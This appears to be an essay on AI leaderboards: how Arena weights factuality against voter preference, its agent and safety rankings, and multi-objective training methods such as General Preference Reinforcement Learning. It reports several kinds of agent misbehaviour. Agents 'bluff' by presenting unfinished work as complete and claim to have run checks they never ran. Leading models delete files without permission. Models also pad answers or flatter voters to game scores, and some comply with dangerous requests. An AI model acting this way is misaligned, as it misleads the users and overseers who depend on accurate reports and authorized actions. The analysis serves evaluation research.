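An answer that makes no claims never loses on factuality, so Arena relies on human votes to penalize models that avoid saying anything. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this as a reason not to set the factuality weight at 100%. It also calls the checking "very pedantic". A long, useful answer that is 90% true loses on factuality to a very short one that is entirely true, although most people would prefer the long one.

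Averaging could also let a model raise its factuality score by padding an answer with obvious truths. An answer with one true claim and one false claim scores about 50%. If the model adds eight obvious truths, the score rises to about 90%, even though the false claim is still there. Voters also tend to reward longer answers.

### Popular models and accurate models

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles.

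| | Text | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Battles with at least one checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims that were true | 87% | 89% |

At 87% accuracy per claim, about half of all answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim if errors were independent. Accuracy varied slightly by subject and was lowest for legal and government questions.

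Preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the factuality weight rose. The pattern differed by provider:

| Models | Change in score as the factuality weight rises |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok | Up or flat |
| Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini | Down or flat |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 | Sharply down |
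| Most open models | Down |

Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 were exceptions among the open models. These results are for models available in July 2026, and all of these companies except Baidu have since had newer models on Arena.

### Do these results show narrowing?

The drop among top models is weak evidence of narrowing, because a low correlation between preference and factuality would produce it anyway. If the correlation were 0.3, we would expect a model two standard deviations above average in voter preference to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in factuality. Giving factuality more weight would then lower the model's score even if no company had ever trained a model on votes.

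The ranking also compares finished models that differ in size, data and training methods, so it can't isolate the effect of optimizing votes. Isolating that effect would require comparing two copies of one model, one trained with a reward based on votes and the other without it.

Trends over time are a little more informative. Nearly every provider's models became more popular with voters, but only OpenAI's also became steadily more factual. Google's and Anthropic's stayed about as factual over the past year. This is consistent with the idea that optimizing a single score narrows quality, but equally consistent with accuracy being harder to improve than popularity.

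Grok is the most suggestive case. Grok 4 had good factual accuracy, but the Grok 4.1 models were much less accurate, which fits the narrowing that xAI's own sycophancy tests suggested. Accuracy improved again in later Grok models. One of these, Grok 4.3, was far less popular with voters, but Arena doesn't report such a drop for Grok 4.20 or 4.5, so greater accuracy doesn't have to make a model less popular.

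### A weighted sum still allows trading

Suppose a developer finds a change in style that would gain a model 40 preference points and cost it 60 factuality points. Arena fits both kinds of result together, but a weighted average is a reasonable approximation of the combined score. The change in that score is

at a weight of 25%: 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 60 = +15

at a weight of 50%: 0.50 × 40 − 0.50 × 60 = −10.

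The developer scores higher with the less accurate version whenever factuality has a weight below 40%. At Arena's default weight, a one-point gain in preference offsets a three-point loss in factuality. Arena expects that inaccurate models "will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard", but that depends on how much users prefer them.

Giving accuracy a higher weight changes how much usefulness makes up for a loss of accuracy, but a developer can still raise the total score by improving one while making the other worse. At a weight of 50%, a developer could raise it by making answers more accurate but less useful. Choosing the weight means deciding how much of one quality is worth giving up for another, and checking more claims doesn't answer that question.

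A minimum threshold works differently. The ranking excludes every model below a certain level of factuality and orders the rest by preference. The choice of rule can determine the winner, as with these three invented models:

| Model | Preference | Factuality | Combined, 25% weight | Combined, 50% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1380 | **1470** | 1440 |
| B | 1470 | 1450 | 1465 | 1460 |
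| C | 1440 | 1500 | 1455 | **1470** |

Model A wins at a weight of 25% and model C at 50%. If the ranking requires at least 1400 points for factuality, model A is excluded and model B wins on preference.

The threshold stops A from making up for its errors with popularity. But B gets no credit for scoring 50 points above the minimum, so its developer could give up those points to win more votes. Manheim describes a similar effect in aviation. After a rule limited flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, which may have left crews more overworked than before. A threshold also means that a small measurement error can decide whether a model near it passes.

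Thresholds suit qualities such as safety, because charm can't make up for serious harm. When people are willing to trade one quality for another, such as detail for brevity, a weighted sum is a better fit.

The third option is to publish the scores separately and let readers decide. A lawyer might choose model C, while someone writing a birthday speech might choose A. Manheim points out that a total can also hide patterns in the scores it combines. One school can do better than another with every group of students and still have a lower overall average, because more of its students come from the lower-scoring groups.

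Separate scores have their own problems. A company can advertise whichever ranking it leads. A developer choosing which version of a model to release still has to weigh the scores against each other, even if nobody writes the weights down.

### Arena's separate rankings for agents

Arena has moved towards separate scores in its rankings of AI agents. Its first agent ranking, launched in June 2026, averaged five signals: steerability, recovery from failed commands, whether users marked a task as a success, whether they praised the agent more than they complained, and whether the agent tried to use tools that don't exist (Arena, 2026).

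Arena also noticed that agents sometimes presented unfinished work as complete, which it called "bluffing". None of these signals measured bluffing directly, and a bluff could raise the score, since a user who believes it may mark the task as a success.

On 8 October, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, a separate ranking that measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena reports that newer models did better, but that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

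Arena updated its agent methods again on 18 November. Four days later it was publishing an overall agent ranking alongside separate ones for alignment, work, coding, chat, task outcome, steering and tool use. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows why the separate figures are useful. These are its top three models, all at their maximum effort setting:

| Model | Coding Index | Task completion score | Median cost per task |
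|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |

The index combines task completion with praise, steerability and reliable use of commands. Fable 5.2 leads it by 107 points, but Sonnet 5.5 is slightly ahead on task completion at about a quarter of the cost. Someone who mainly wants finished tasks would make a poor choice by looking only at the total.

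Even a single quality may need more than one number. On 3 December, Arena published a preview of an agent safety ranking, which the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026) describes. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, in an environment with no internet access. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once in five tries with 28.8% of requests. For the most permissive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the figures were 44.2% and 68.3%. Someone with bad intentions can ask again after a refusal, so the higher figure is a better guide to the risk they pose.

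### Training on several scores

A ranking can keep several scores separate, but each training step has to change the model in a single direction, so most training methods still combine the scores at some point.

Written rubrics make it easier to see what a score includes. For models that generate images, *RubricRL* (2025) writes a checklist for each prompt, with criteria such as whether the requested objects are correct, and lets users adjust what the reward includes. But when criteria are yes-or-no, two answers that meet the same ones tie even if one meets them much better. *RUBRIC-ARROW* reduces such ties by scoring criteria with probabilities.

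A rubric can still leave out or underweight important qualities, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics did with conciseness.

One alternative is to learn the rubric from data. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary reward models for images are opaque and expensive to train. Their method scores images on many candidate criteria, then fits a regression that sets most of the weights to zero, leaving a short weighted list. According to the project page (2026), the method then expands the list using pairs of images that are hard to tell apart correctly. This makes the rubric match people's preferences more closely. But if people overlook a flaw, their choices won't lead the method to add a criterion for it.

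Rubrics can also supplement votes. In October 2026 Arena trained image models using a rubric combined with a reward based on 5 million votes, and one of them, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's image ranking. This shows that the combination can produce images people like, but because the ranking is also based on votes, it isn't an independent check on the qualities that voters miss.

Other methods try to avoid fixed weights. *Calibrated Multi Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, 2025) chooses training examples from Pareto frontiers. An image is on the upper frontier if no other image in the batch scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. Training then favors images from the upper frontier over those from the lower one.

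Using the upper frontier avoids having to decide how much of one quality is worth how much of another, but it doesn't guarantee balance. If three images score 9 and 1, 6 and 6, and 1 and 9 on two qualities, all three are on the frontier. An image can therefore count as a good example despite being terrible in one respect.

*MIRO* conditions an image model on several rewards during its main training, rather than optimizing one reward afterwards. It argues that using a single reward makes images less varied and less faithful to the prompt. It reports faster training and better images, including leading results on a test of whether a model combines objects correctly.

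### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

The most ambitious of these methods for text keeps several aspects of preference apart until late in the calculation. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a reward model with a single output lets training exploit whichever quality the output is most sensitive to. Their method uses three axes, which a preference model learns from human and AI preference data:

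1. The model being trained writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. The preference model gives each answer two numbers, a and b, on each axis. The first answer's advantage over the second on that axis is b₁a₂ − a₁b₂.
3. The algorithm averages each answer's advantage over the other seven, separately for each axis.
4. On each axis, it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.
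5. It adds the three results and makes answers with a high total more likely.

If a is the same for every answer, the formula in step 2 depends only on the difference in b, much as the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference in strength. When a varies, the formula can also represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Step 4 stops an axis from dominating just because its scores vary more. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 on one axis and 0.1 on another, and an answer scores 0.4 above average on the first and 0.2 below average on the second. Adding these differences gives +0.2, so training would encourage the answer. Dividing each difference by its axis's standard deviation first gives +1 and −2, which add up to −1, so training would discourage it.

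The method also has a drift monitor, which tracks how much of the variation among answers comes from each axis. If these shares move too far from their starting values, the monitor reduces the weight of the axes whose shares have grown and increases the weight of the others. It also strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Umer and colleagues criticize earlier multi-objective methods for optimizing a weighted sum, but step 5 is also a weighted sum. In their main experiments, the three axes start with equal weights. They prove that an answer that exploits one axis gets a lower total than a balanced answer if its weighted losses on the other axes exceed its weighted gain on that one. This is true of any weighted sum, and if the gain is larger than the losses, the exploitative answer still gets the higher total.

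### What the experiments found

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B for three passes through a set of prompts and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. They also tested versions of the method with parts removed, and a similar training method with an ordinary reward model.

| Version | Win rate | Answer length compared with the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 56.5% | – |
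| Drift monitor off | 52.8% | 9% longer |
| All three axes scaled together | 52.3% | 32% longer |
| One axis | 44.2% | 9% longer |
| Ordinary reward model | 41.9% | 18% longer |

The full method also did best on three other benchmarks, though often by small margins. It wrote shorter answers than any other method that used a reward model, which is good evidence that it reduced the incentive to pad. Scaling the axes separately seems to matter most for length, since answers became much longer without it.

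It is less clear how much of the higher win rate comes from keeping the axes apart. Going from one axis to three raised the win rate by 12 points, but the version that scaled all three together also gained 8 of those points. A three-axis preference model may simply predict preferences better. Two other training methods used the same kind of model and produced much longer answers, so it doesn't prevent padding by itself.

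The drift monitor's benefit grew with more training. After five passes, the win rate was 56.5% with the monitor and 47.8% without it. But after two passes, the unmonitored model had reached 55.9%, while the monitored one was at 54.0%. Comparing the best result from each run reduces the monitor's advantage to about one percentage point. Its main benefit is that developers don't have to know when to stop training.

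The monitor could also respond wrongly to some kinds of exploitation. If all eight answers become equally padded, the exploited axis's share of the variation shrinks, and the monitor would increase that axis's weight. The monitor helped in these experiments, so this may be rare in practice.

Umer and colleagues acknowledge several limits. If the preference model doesn't represent a quality, their method can't protect it, and scaling can amplify the preference model's biases. They haven't proved that the monitor's adjustments stabilize. Their main results come from one starting model, one preference dataset and one set of prompts, although preliminary tests on three other models also showed gains.

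The axes also aren't guaranteed to match particular qualities. The researchers describe them as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness, but the preference model learned them without those labels. The benchmarks use AI judges to rate general quality, and the researchers didn't separately test whether the trained model was more accurate or safer. Their results are therefore much better evidence about length than about whether quality narrowed.

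### Every list leaves something out

The proofs about incomplete scores apply to any list of measures, however long, that omits something competing for the same effort. Adding measures may also achieve little if they share a weakness. Manheim gives the example of testing students in more subjects, which doesn't help if they cheat on all the tests. The halo effect is a similar weakness when an AI judge rates several qualities in one reply. Asking people for a separate verdict on accuracy may not help either, as Wu and Aji found with crowd workers. A new measure is most useful when it adds information, as Arena's web searches do.

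Developers can revise the list of qualities they score when they notice that a quality is getting worse. Manheim recommends deciding in advance when to review a measure and which events should trigger an earlier review. Arena did something similar when it began scoring deceptive completion in October, after noticing bluffing in June. But the harm may occur before the revision, as when OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process only after a sycophantic model had reached its users.

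A second reply is to keep some measures out of training and use them only as checks. People can't deliberately exploit a measure they don't know about, but Manheim warns that they work out what is being measured as they see results. He suggests using a secret measure once and then replacing it, as schools do with exam questions. Another option is to announce a list of possible measures and choose their weights at random or after the work is done, although people may find that unfair.

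Keeping a measure out of training doesn't fully protect it from optimization. If a developer rejects ten versions of a model for doing badly on an audit and releases the eleventh, the audit has helped select the model. The released version's audit score may then be too high, for the same reason that the best of 27 Arena scores is. Using new questions for the final check would largely remove that bias.

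The third reply is that a list doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, science, art and sport count for nothing. Even a crude measure, such as hours spent on art, reduces the pressure to drop the subject. Some qualities left off the list may also improve when the measured ones do.

Scoring only some qualities is least likely to be enough when an omitted quality conflicts with a measured one. For example, a rubric that rewards completeness encourages longer, less concise answers, and adding ten more criteria for facts to include would make them longer still. The developer needs a criterion that penalizes unnecessary length and has enough weight to influence the overall score.
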